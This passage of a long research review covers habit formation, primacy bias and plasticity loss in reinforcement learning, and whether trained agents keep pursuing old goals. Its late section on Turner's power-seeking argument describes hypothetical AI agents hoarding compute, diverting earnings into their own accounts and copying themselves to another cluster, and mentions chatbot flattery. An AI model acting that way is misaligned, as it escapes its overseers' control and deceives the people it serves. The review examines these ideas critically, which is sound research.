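Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig developed a different account, published in full in 2019. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, assigns both stored values and planning to the goal-directed system, since both choose actions for the reward they are expected to bring. In this account, a habit is a separate tendency to repeat whatever one has often done in the same situation, regardless of how it turned out. When the goal-directed system chooses an action many times for its reward, the repetition can make that action a habit.

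The difference is clearest when reward stops. Suppose habit strength moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 each time the agent performs the action. The same 22 unrewarded presses that lower a stored value from 1 to about 0.10 would raise a habit strength of 0.5 to about 0.95. The habit can weaken only after something else makes the agent choose differently.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with two actions. Action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the reward rates swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the agent soon learned that B was better, but the habit part kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. In the meantime, the agent's choices depended on how much weight each part had. The weighting had shifted towards habit during the long first phase, and it shifted back after the swap.

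Several findings favour this account over the idea that habits are stored values. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people's reliance on planning predicted how well they responded to devaluation, but their reliance on stored values did not. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) argues that learning from stored values is driven entirely by outcomes, so it cannot account for behaviour that ignores them. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), models fitted to people's choices indicated that habits grew only through repetition. This evidence is indirect because it depends on which models the researchers compared, but it fits the finding that habits appear under time pressure.

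### A simulated habit in a neural network

Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent in which a habit can form and then slow down later learning. It has two recurrent neural networks of the same size, which receive the same inputs. The control network chooses every action and learns from reward by a policy-gradient method. The default network learns to copy the control network's choices. Training maximises

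E[R] − α KL(π‖π₀) − β C(π₀)

where E[R] is the expected reward, π is the control network's policy and π₀ is the default network's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the control network's action probabilities depart from the default network's. C measures the complexity of the default network. The habit simulation used α = 0.1 and β = 1.

Moskovitz and colleagues limited the default network's complexity by multiplying its weights by random noise and training it to tolerate as much noise as possible. Noisy weights can hold less information, so the default network learns simple behaviour that is right most of the time. In a navigation task, a cue told the agent to go to one corner in 90% of episodes and to the opposite corner in the rest. The complete agent followed the cue, but with the control network disabled, it ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent corner.

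The habit simulation was a two-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with different rewards. Pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 half the time, and "leisure" always gave 0.1. Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents for 100 to 2,000 trials, in steps of 100. They then removed the lever's reward and continued training for another 750 trials. In one version leisure still gave 0.1, and in another it gave 0.1 half the time and 1.1 the other half.

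At the end of the 750 trials, agents with longer initial training were more likely to press the lever. After short training, the control network could change its behaviour quickly because the default network had not yet learned to press. After long training, the default network strongly favoured pressing the lever, and the control network was penalised for doing anything else. Disabling the default network reduced the effect.

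We can calculate the strength of this pull by holding the default policy fixed. The best control policy then multiplies the default odds of pressing by e^(d/α), where d is the average reward for pressing minus the average reward for leisure. Once pressing no longer earns a reward, d is −0.1, and the best control policy divides the default odds by about 2.7.

| Default probability of pressing | Average reward for leisure | Best control probability of pressing |
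|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 27% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 87% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 4.5% |

The habit is therefore weaker when the alternative is much better than when it is only slightly better. The habit also fades over time, because the default network gradually copies the control network's new choices, which lowers the odds again.

Another simulation used two options whose chances of reward drifted from trial to trial. The agent tended to repeat its earlier choices whether or not they had been rewarded, as rats do in the same task, but a version without the default network did not. Moskovitz and colleagues regard such inflexibility as a drawback of a design that usually helps. Their agent learned new tasks faster than one without the complexity penalty, as long as the new tasks resembled the old ones.

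In the lever simulation, the lever stopped producing reward, so this was not an outcome devaluation test, in which the lever would go on producing something the agent no longer valued. The agents also kept learning during the 750 trials, and their networks had only five hidden units each. Moskovitz and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern in the animal data, not its size. The simulation shows that a neural network can acquire a habit that strengthens with training if a second network copies its behaviour and the first is penalised for departing from the copy.

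### How far the word "habit" fits trained models

None of these experiments devalues an outcome for a language model, so the comparison has to rest on how such models learn. In its loosest sense, "habit" fits well for an agent that has read that the promotion is over and still offers the discount code, because its behaviour is insensitive to the outcome, like a well-trained rat's. The human studies give reason for caution even here, since the agent may not have connected the notice with the code, or may offer it for another reason, such as pleasing the customer.

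The theories of how habits form fit less well. Under a policy gradient, an action that makes no difference to the reward stays about as frequent as it was, as the earlier derivation showed, whereas in the account of Miller and colleagues, repetition alone would make it more frequent. Training a model to imitate its own past outputs, regardless of reward, is closer to learning by repetition. Theories based on stored values do not match exactly either, because a policy can favour an action without storing any estimate of its value. An ordinary language model also has no separate habit network that competes with a planner, although a single network may well contain both kinds of computation.

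The closest parallel is with the penalty in the Moskovitz simulation. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a similar penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a fixed copy from before that round of training. Suppose the copy offers discount codes in 40% of conversations and each offer now lowers the reward by 0.01. If we treat the offer as a single choice and again set α to 0.1, the best policy still offers codes in about 38% of conversations. Further training would not lower the rate, because the fixed copy, unlike the default network, does not change to match the new behaviour.

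Repeating an action does not ingrain it further in a released model with frozen weights, though it may in people and rats. The word "habit" also suggests that repetition has this effect, so it can mislead when applied to such a model.

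## Primacy bias: why early training outweighs later training

During training, an agent may learn from the same few experiences thousands of times. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that an agent can fit its earliest data so closely that it learns poorly from everything afterwards. They took the term "primacy bias" from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to give too much weight to the first facts they hear.

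Many agents that play games or control robots keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Each entry, called a transition, records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the next situation. To learn, the agent draws a random batch of transitions and adjusts its weights to fit them. The replay ratio is the number of these updates per new step in the environment. Developers raise it so that the agent learns more from each step, which helps when steps are slow or expensive.

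### Why the oldest data get the most training

In the simplest design, every transition in the buffer has the same chance of entering a batch, but older transitions have been available for more batches. Suppose the agent draws β transitions per step, where β is the replay ratio times the batch size. When the buffer holds j transitions, the agent draws each one β/j times on average. By step N, it has therefore drawn the transition from step t

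β × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

times, which is close to β ln(N/t) unless t is very small. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, prove bounds of this form. With a batch size of 256, a replay ratio of 1 and a run of a million steps, the agent trains on its very first transition about 3,700 times. It trains on a transition from the halfway point about 177 times, and on one from step 900,000 about 27 times. If updates begin immediately, more than half of those 3,700 repetitions come within the first 1,000 steps.

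A higher replay ratio multiplies all these counts equally, so the balance between old and new data stays the same. But the network changes much more before the agent has collected much data. At a replay ratio of 32, the agent makes 32,000 updates during its first 1,000 steps, with at most 1,000 transitions to learn from. The damage can also compound, because an agent that behaves badly collects less useful data.

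### Priming and resets

Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case of primacy bias with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method that trains a policy alongside a second network that estimates the value of actions. One agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, did not help at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

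Nikishin and colleagues checked whether an agent that did badly at nine updates per step had failed because it never encountered anything worth learning. They gave its buffer to a fresh agent with the same settings, which improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the fault lay in the first agent's network.

Their remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the buffer. For SAC, they reset all layers every 200,000 steps. After a reset, an agent that had already mastered its task regained its old score within a few thousand steps. In tests with another agent, they also emptied the buffer, and that agent had to learn almost from scratch.

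They measured the benefit on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Replay ratio | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets seem to hurt at a replay ratio of 1, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. At high ratios, they help a lot. With the best settings for each version, resets raised SAC's score from 501 to 656 and that of DrQ, an agent that learns from images, from 569 to 762.

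The results on Atari 100k, a test of 26 video games with a strict limit on playing time, are more mixed. Resetting only the last layer of the SPR agent raised its interquartile mean score from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The ordinary mean rose from 0.578 to 0.911, but more than half of that gain came from a single game, Up N Down. The agent scored lower with resets on eight of the 26 games.

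### What goes wrong in the network

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment on an easier task and found that the agents did recover, though slowly. They also questioned whether overfitting was the cause. An overfitted agent should estimate values correctly for the data it has trained on, but these agents came to overestimate those values enormously.

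SAC's estimate of an action's value depends on its estimate for the action it would take next, which may not appear in the buffer. If the second estimate is too high, it raises the first. Momentum in the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, can then push the estimates higher still. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the value network's internal features to a fixed length, the primed agent began learning at once. On a wider set of tasks, an agent with this change at a replay ratio of 8 did about as well on average as an ordinary agent with resets at a ratio of 32. Resets still helped at the higher ratio, so inflated values are not the only problem. The inflation also began at arbitrary points in training, so "primacy" describes only part of what happens.

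Another likely cause is a loss of plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call a unit dormant if its average activity is a tiny fraction of its layer's average. In agents learning Atari games, dormant units became more common as training went on, especially at high replay ratios. The researchers attribute this mainly to moving targets, since the agent learns from value estimates that change as its network changes. In support of this explanation, they found that an image classifier's dormant units decreased in number when the labels were fixed and increased when the labels were repeatedly shuffled. Giving dormant units new random input weights let the game-playing agents benefit from replay ratios that otherwise made their performance collapse.

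Networks can lose plasticity without a replay buffer. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to distinguish one pair of categories after another. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th they did little or no better than a linear classifier. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, a policy-gradient method that discards its data after a few updates. Its performance improved for about three million steps, then collapsed, although the task had not changed. Continually reinitialising a very small share of the least-used units while slightly penalising large weights prevented the collapse.

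*SingularClip* (2026) lists out-of-date optimiser statistics and a falling effective learning rate as further causes of plasticity loss, alongside dormant units. The effective learning rate falls because normalisation layers cancel out the scale of the weights, so an update of a given size has less effect once the weights have grown. Evidence conflicts on whether normalisation helps. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues that it helps to stop units from freezing but may not revive frozen ones, while Dohare and colleagues found that it made plasticity loss worse. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), a network with layer normalisation lost plasticity in all ten runs on the same image problem.

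The loss of plasticity also depends on the task and the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds it much less serious when tasks change gradually. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large networks with many connections left out no longer need resets.

Kang and colleagues argue that resets alone are not enough, because the agent still draws old transitions more often than new ones. In their experiment, an agent with seven resets, the last at step 800,000, still fit recent data poorly. However, between the last reset and step one million, the network draws each transition from before that reset only about twice as often as one from step 900,000. Without any resets, it would draw the very first transition more than 130 times as often as the one from step 900,000. When Kang and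 colleagues gradually reduced the chance of drawing old transitions and added new layers during training, final scores rose by 53% on one task and 27% on another, compared with resets alone.

### Blocked learning and surviving behaviour

These experiments mostly show that agents fail to learn, not that old behaviours survive. They measure scores rather than how often an agent repeats an action that training used to reward. A low score could mean that the old behaviour persists or that the agent no longer does anything well. The ant, for example, had learned to walk and then lost both the walk and the ability to relearn it. An old behaviour can also survive when the agent's network is still fully able to learn. In the earlier derivation, the shop's agent keeps opening the offers page because doing so does not reduce its reward.

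Blocked learning produces a vestigial behaviour only if early training established the behaviour and later rewards favour dropping it. The network must also be able to perform the old behaviour but be too rigid to respond to those rewards. Nikishin and colleagues' buffer test suggests a way to check for this rigidity. A developer could train the old agent and a fresh one on the same new data. If only the fresh agent learns the better behaviour, the problem is in the old network. If neither does, the problem is probably in the data or the reward.

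A replay buffer can also preserve a behaviour without any loss of plasticity. Suppose the shop's agent learns from stored conversations, and each discount offer earned a reward of 0.4 during the promotion but earns −0.1 afterwards. If the network's inputs don't distinguish the two periods, it will learn the average reward, which stays positive until the newer offers in the buffer outnumber the older ones by four to one. If the shop reset the network but kept this buffer, the network would relearn the habit, so the shop would have to delete or rescore the old records.

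Reviving dormant units does not directly remove an old behaviour either. When Sokar and colleagues deleted such units during training, the agents performed as well as before, so the units contributed little to the agents' behaviour. Reviving them gives the network more capacity to learn, but a new behaviour still has to earn more reward than the old one.

### Language models trained on fresh samples

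In reinforcement learning on a language model, the current model usually writes new answers, and training discards them after one or a few updates. The oldest answers are therefore not reused thousands of times. GRPO, the method described earlier, also has no value network whose estimates could become inflated. Two main causes of the original effect are thus largely absent, but the model already has a long training history when reinforcement learning begins.

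The closest equivalent to priming is too much supervised fine-tuning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a four-billion-parameter model after 2 and 32 passes through the same mathematics examples. The copies solved 15.2% and 15.8% of test problems, but the copy trained for 32 passes improved less in later reinforcement learning. Its next-token choices were less varied, with an entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the copy trained for 2 passes. For a choice between two tokens, these entropies correspond to picking the less likely one about 0.4% and 4.5% of the time.

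A habit learned in fine-tuning could survive in this way, because reinforcement learning would include few attempts without it. But lack of variety is probably not the full explanation, because the overtrained copy's weights moved less than the other copy's even though its gradients, which are used to update the weights, were larger. Moving the weights partway back towards the base model and fully restoring selected units made later training effective again. Liu and colleagues measured task performance, so their results do not show that any particular habit survived.

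In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend the term "primacy bias" to the influence of pre-training. RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. They trained an image classifier on some digits far more than others, then applied reinforcement learning. The more uneven the initial training was, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits.

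They found a similar but smaller effect in a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 68.8% of a set of olympiad problems at least once in 128 attempts. Training on a full set of mathematics problems reduced this to 67.9%, while training only on the hard ones raised it to 69.9%. Much longer training on hard problems made the model forget how to solve easier ones.

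*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers an explanation that does not depend on stored data. Training a model on its own attempts mainly reinforces what it does on problems it can already solve. Early successes therefore influence later training, as early data do in a replay buffer.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning left several released models close to their starting points. A linear approximation based on the starting weights predicted the new models' outputs well, with a KL divergence of at most 0.125. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. The models also differed in the amount of training and the data used, so the type of training may not explain the whole gap. But if reinforcement learning usually changes a model this little, many older behaviours may survive because nothing in the new training affects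 them.

Language models can also lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. At intervals, they tested how efficiently a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this, but the larger models did so later. Three small models also got worse when the languages were mixed evenly throughout training, so plasticity loss does not require sudden changes of task. Dormant units did not fully explain the decline, because their number did not keep increasing in one of the models that lost the most plasticity.

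Their fitted curve predicts that the decline begins after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with one billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion in one with seven billion. Both models are well beyond the range of sizes they tested. A single round of fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens, so overtraining on a small set of examples seems a more likely obstacle there than this gradual decline.

### Rewards that make later learning faster

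Earlier training can also increase plasticity. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (November 2026), Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a text game with two buttons. One copy usually received a reward for choosing B and then A, and seldom otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it chose. After 64 updates, both copies learned a similar game with new button names and various target sequences.

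The copy whose rewards depended on its answers learned faster in all eight pairs, with an average advantage of 4.02 percentage points. Both kinds of copy reached about the same performance after 16 updates, so the difference was in speed. Schulz then trained more copies without the game's rewards, to test whether dependent rewards had helped one copy or independent rewards had harmed the other. Compared with these, the copies with dependent rewards gained 3.81 points more, while their partners gained 0.56 points more, a difference that could be chance. The effect therefore came mostly from the benefit of dependent rewards.

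The paired copies had also practised different answers, which could explain much of the advantage. In a second experiment, Schulz trained 16 pairs on identical answers written in advance, with the same number of rewards. One copy in each pair always received its rewards after the sequence B then A, while the other's rewards followed no rule. The copy with consistent rewards learned a new three-step task faster in every pair, by 8.67 points on average. In a linear approximation of the copies from the first experiment, the advantage came from how strongly each update changed their answers, which a test of the answers themselves would not have revealed.

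A strong old behaviour therefore need not slow a model's learning. In the first experiment, the copies with dependent rewards gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 practice games, compared with 634 for their partners, and still learned the new game faster. But when Schulz repeated the experiment from eight other starting models, the advantage of dependent rewards was only 0.61 points if the new target reversed the old rule, which could be due to chance. All the copies had practised the reversed sequence in a side task, which may have reduced the difference. There is thus little evidence that such rewards make the old behaviour itself easier to undo, especially as Schulz measured learning in a new game, not how long the old answer lasted in the original one.

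## Goals that keep their value after the task changes

An agent may learn a new task well and still pursue what the old task rewarded. To measure this, Brown and Young trained agents to find one coloured object in a maze and then a different one, and afterwards let them choose between objects. The agents tended to keep favouring the colour and shape of the first goal.

### The maze study

Every maze was a new eight-by-eight grid with walls on about a fifth of its squares. The agent received an image of the whole maze and moved one square at a time. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. If it had not reached the goal after 200 steps, the episode ended. The goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

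Brown and Young used PPO to train one agent on each object for three million steps. They then trained separate copies of each agent for another three million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue second goals because the network receives red and blue in the same way, each through its own colour channel. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

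In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one, if either, the agent reached first. They added a colour and two shapes that these agents had never seen, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

Brown and Young tested whether agents that had only learned to find a red cross would choose consistently or at random when the maze held two other objects, such as a blue ring and a green diamond. They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B was σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function from the earlier derivation. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This is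 an average over nearly 300 agents, including others that trained with a decoy object in the maze. In what follows, an agent's "value" for an object or a feature means a score of this kind. It summarises the agent's choices and does not imply that the agent feels desire.

After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, one agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. Brown and Young compared them with control agents whose training was the same except that the first goal lacked the feature in question. The two-stage agents valued features that had appeared only in their first goal much more than the controls did. Their remaining pursuit of those features is vestigial by the definition used here. It is also more flexible than a fixed response, since every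 maze was new and the agent had to find a new route to the object.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the value the agent placed on that feature and taught it less about the second goal's other feature. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Swapping the two stages could therefore substantially change the agent's final values. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

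They relate these results to plasticity loss, but the agents could clearly still learn. Their scores usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. Some scores did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. Such an agent could earn most of the available reward by following the old feature, so the new one could add little.

### A model with a fixed target

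Brown and Young's model makes this idea precise. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and each stage of training changes the features of the current goal until the goal as a whole reaches a fixed target. The target is 1/τ, where τ is the strength of an entropy bonus. In the full model some features learn faster than others, and training on one can affect another. If we ignore these differences, each of the goal's two features makes up half of the remaining gap:

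new feature value = old feature value + (T − V)/2

where T is the target and V is the goal's value before that stage.

Suppose T is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. When training switches to a black cross, cross already contributes 2, which leaves a gap of 2, so black rises to 1 and cross to 3. Red stays at 2. The red cross is now worth 5 and the black cross 4, so the agent picks the red cross in σ(5 − 4) ≈ 73% of choices between the two, although its latest training rewarded only the black cross.

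| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross worth | Black cross worth | Red cross chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| Black cross only (control) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Red cross, then black cross with a red cross as decoy | −1.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 1% |

The control agent picks the red cross 12% of the time because it has learned to value crosses, so the earlier training accounts for 61 of the 73 percentage points. The agent chooses the old goal more often than the new one only because the two goals share a shape. If the second goal were a black ring, both goals would end up worth 4 and the agent would choose each half the time.

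Red keeps its value for the same reason that the shop's agent keeps opening the offers page. The second stage contains no red objects, so a preference for them never reduces the agent's reward. If every maze in that stage also contains a decoy, a red cross that earns nothing, going to it gets in the way of the reward. In the full model, training then lowers the value of red as well as raising the value of black, and it stops only when the agent picks the black cross about 98% of the time. The decoy figures are predictions from solving the model's equations with equal feature weights, not measurements.

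Brown and Young point out that the idea resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns only from the difference between the outcome and what it expected. If a tone fully predicts food, and an experimenter then presents a light together with the tone, the animal learns little about the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and it corresponds to the low value of black in the worked example.

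The model's average error, measured as a KL divergence from the agents' actual choices, was 0.151. Assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes gave an error of 0.368, and a version of the model that used only the last stage of training gave 0.204. A version that used both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153. The gap widened when Brown and Young fitted the models to one-stage agents and tested them on two-stage agents (0.202 without the order, 0.185 with it). These results are strong evidence that the first stage matters, but weaker evidence for the particular sequence of steps in the worked example.

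The effect is also smaller when the same calculation uses the fitted numbers, with the red cross getting about 65% of choices instead of the example's 73%. The fitted target is about 1.4, and shapes count for more than colours. The cross counts most, and black, the colour of the walls, counts least.

These are toy mazes, and Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. The many combinations partly make up for this, because many agents test the same pattern. All the agents had the same kind of image-processing network, which may explain the preference for shapes. None went through more than two stages. Brown and Young suggest that far longer training might weaken the old values, but their model does not predict this when there is no decoy, because its values stop changing once the current goal reaches the target.

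### Means that become ends

The objects in the maze study had once earned reward themselves. A further claim, which psychologists have long debated, is that an agent can come to pursue something that was only ever a means to reward. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it, which he called functional autonomy. He was arguing against psychoanalysts and instinct theorists, who traced every adult motive back to a few inborn drives.

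His examples are mostly from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding after he becomes rich. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work loses him money. These cases are easy to recognise but hard to interpret, since the banker may miss the company or the open air, which may have mattered to him from the start.

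Allport also cited experiments on rats. Some rats learned a habit when hungry and often performed it when full. Others learned a long route to food and kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In a study by Willard Olson, a coating on the rats' ears made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the study began, they still did both very often, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. These behaviours outlasted their purpose, but they do not show that the rats wanted anything new. A rat on the old route may only be repeating a response, whereas an animal with a motive, as Allport describes it, would get past obstacles and look for opportunities to act on it.

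The psychologist William McDougall objected to Allport's claim that means turn into drives. If it were true, the skills people have practised most, such as walking and speaking, should be their strongest drives, yet people usually walk to get somewhere. Allport accepted the point and narrowed his claim. He wrote that only a skill someone is still perfecting has this power, and that interests such as art and science last because nobody ever finishes with them. On this narrower claim, a fully mastered routine should become only a means again, but an activity with no natural stopping point, such as accumulating money, could still become a goal in itself.

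### Turner's argument about power

Many researchers expect capable AI agents to seek power, such as money or computing capacity, because it helps with almost any goal. They call power a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states this claim in terms of decision theory and finds some truth in it. He adds that the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

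On that view, an agent seeks power because its other goals call for it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that trained agents may also come to seek power for its own sake. His argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce and generalise behaviour that gets tasks done reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
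4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking again and again.
6. The reinforced circuits will probably give priority to gaining power for the AI itself, and not only for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. (Another version of the argument says only that there is "a decent chance" of this.)

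The first two premises describe how developers already train agents. The third is plausible if renting a server counts as seeking power, but then "seeking power" must have the same mild sense in the conclusion, and an agent that likes to rent servers is not obviously dangerous. The fourth can fail if the user supplies everything the task needs. If the third and fourth hold, the fifth follows from how reinforcement learning works.

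The argument depends mostly on its sixth premise. Successful training is compatible with at least two rules, "acquire what the task needs" and "acquire whatever you can". If every training task needs extra resources, both rules earn the same reward, which gives a policy gradient no basis for favouring either. If some tasks need none, and acquiring them takes time or money, the first rule earns more. So the premise's truth depends a good deal on the mix of tasks, which the argument leaves open.

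Turner's mild example is an agent that reserves slightly more computing capacity than it needs, "just in case", or diverts a little of its earnings into its own account. In his dangerous example, the agent copies itself to another computer cluster and reasons that this is the best way to serve the user. Neither agent needs a long-term plan. He compares this behaviour with flattery in chatbots, which he suspects grew because human raters kept approving of it. He also predicts, though he admits imprecisely, that agents should be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they should seek power in unfamiliar settings in ways that do not seem part of a larger plan.

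### Gwern's objection and the reply

The writer Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and an ordinary instrumental drive. Both predictions already seemed true to him, and he would expect both of any flexible agent. An agent that faces many kinds of tasks benefits from keeping some savings or spare computing capacity, even if it cannot say what they are for. Gwern compared this to buying insurance or adding checks to new code, which are usually unnecessary but sometimes prove useful.

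He also questioned the idea of circuits that want power intrinsically. He argued that every agent, at some level, stops deliberating and acts. A muscle could be said to "intrinsically desire" to contract when it receives the signal, but the movement still serves the person's purposes. Similarly, a part of the network that always pushes towards power could be how the agent carries out a sensible instrumental policy.

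According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner replied that this reverses his point. In his view, any desire belongs to the agent as a whole, not to circuits acting as little agents, and it does not depend on a plan that calls for power. Gwern answered that he did not understand this, and the exchange ended there.

Turner's reply answers the muscle comparison, since he never claimed that the parts want anything, but it leaves the point about insurance unanswered. An agent that keeps spare capacity out of prudence will often act the same way as one that simply likes having it. A third commenter came closer to a measurable difference, suggesting that seeking power has worked so often that the agent tends to seek more of it than the best strategy needs.

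### What would separate the two views

The views make different predictions when a resource is plainly useless, cannot be saved for later and can be collected only by giving something up. Once it knows this, an agent that treats the resource as a means should leave it alone, while one that treats it as an end should still collect it unless it has to give up too much. Ruling out later use is important because Gwern's prudent agent would otherwise collect the resource too.

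The nearest existing test is an older one by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests. Only chests earned reward, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures that showed the keys it was already carrying.

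The agent clearly pursued keys it had no use for, but it had never met a level with spare keys in training, so this is goal misgeneralisation and not yet a vestigial behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a similar result with shields, which protect an agent from monsters while it gathers apples. In 200-step episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, in which the agent sometimes had no monsters left to face, fixed the problem.

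Only some levels can show whether an agent values keys for their own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game and compares two goals, one that rewards only chests and one that rewards keys as well. On most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals produce much the same behaviour, apart from some keys collected too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values keys makes long detours to collect all of them. These are also the levels that would teach an agent during training that keys are only useful for opening chests.

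Unlike a small maze-playing network, a language model can read that a key is useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's openly released model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key 67.3% of the time.

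The two-route result is consistent with Gwern's view, because picking up a key that lies on a shortest route adds no moves. The 50% baseline is also uncertain, since the model might have preferred that side of the grid anyway. The wasted moves are harder to explain as prudence, because the model had the whole map and the key could not help it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, which it may have learned in training. If so, the behaviour could come from text about games rather than from any reward for collecting keys. Determining whether a past reward is responsible would require a control model.

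A better experiment would combine the keys with two-stage training. In the first stage, chests need keys. In the second, the chests are unlocked, the keys remain and each step carries a small penalty. A control agent trains for the same total time, but only on unlocked chests. The experimenter would then measure how many extra steps each agent takes to fetch a key, using new mazes so that a fixed route cannot explain the result. The experimenter should measure this early in the second stage as well as at the end, because many penalised detours should train out even a preference for keys themselves. With a language-model agent, the experimenter could also announce the change and check that the model can correctly describe what a key now does.

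If the first agent stopped giving things up for keys as soon as it had this information, its interest in keys was instrumental. If it continued after showing that it knew keys were useless, that would support Turner's account, at least for keys. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the agent might know that keys are useless but fail to use that knowledge when it acts. Varying how much the agent must give up for a key would help, since such a failure should not depend on that amount in the orderly way that a preference does.

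Brown and Young's maze experiments address only part of this. They show that a network can keep pursuing an old goal by new routes after the reward for it has gone, and Turner's conclusion requires something like that. But the old goal had been the source of the reward, not a step towards it. Pursuing the old goal's features did not reduce the agents' reward in the main second-stage training, and nobody could tell the agents that it was no longer rewarded. The study makes lasting preferences more believable, but it does not show that a means to a reward can become a lasting preference.

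### Rewards that treat means as ends

An agent can also pursue a means as if it were an end because its reward function is wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider reward functions that developers learn from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will keep cooking them, even though she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

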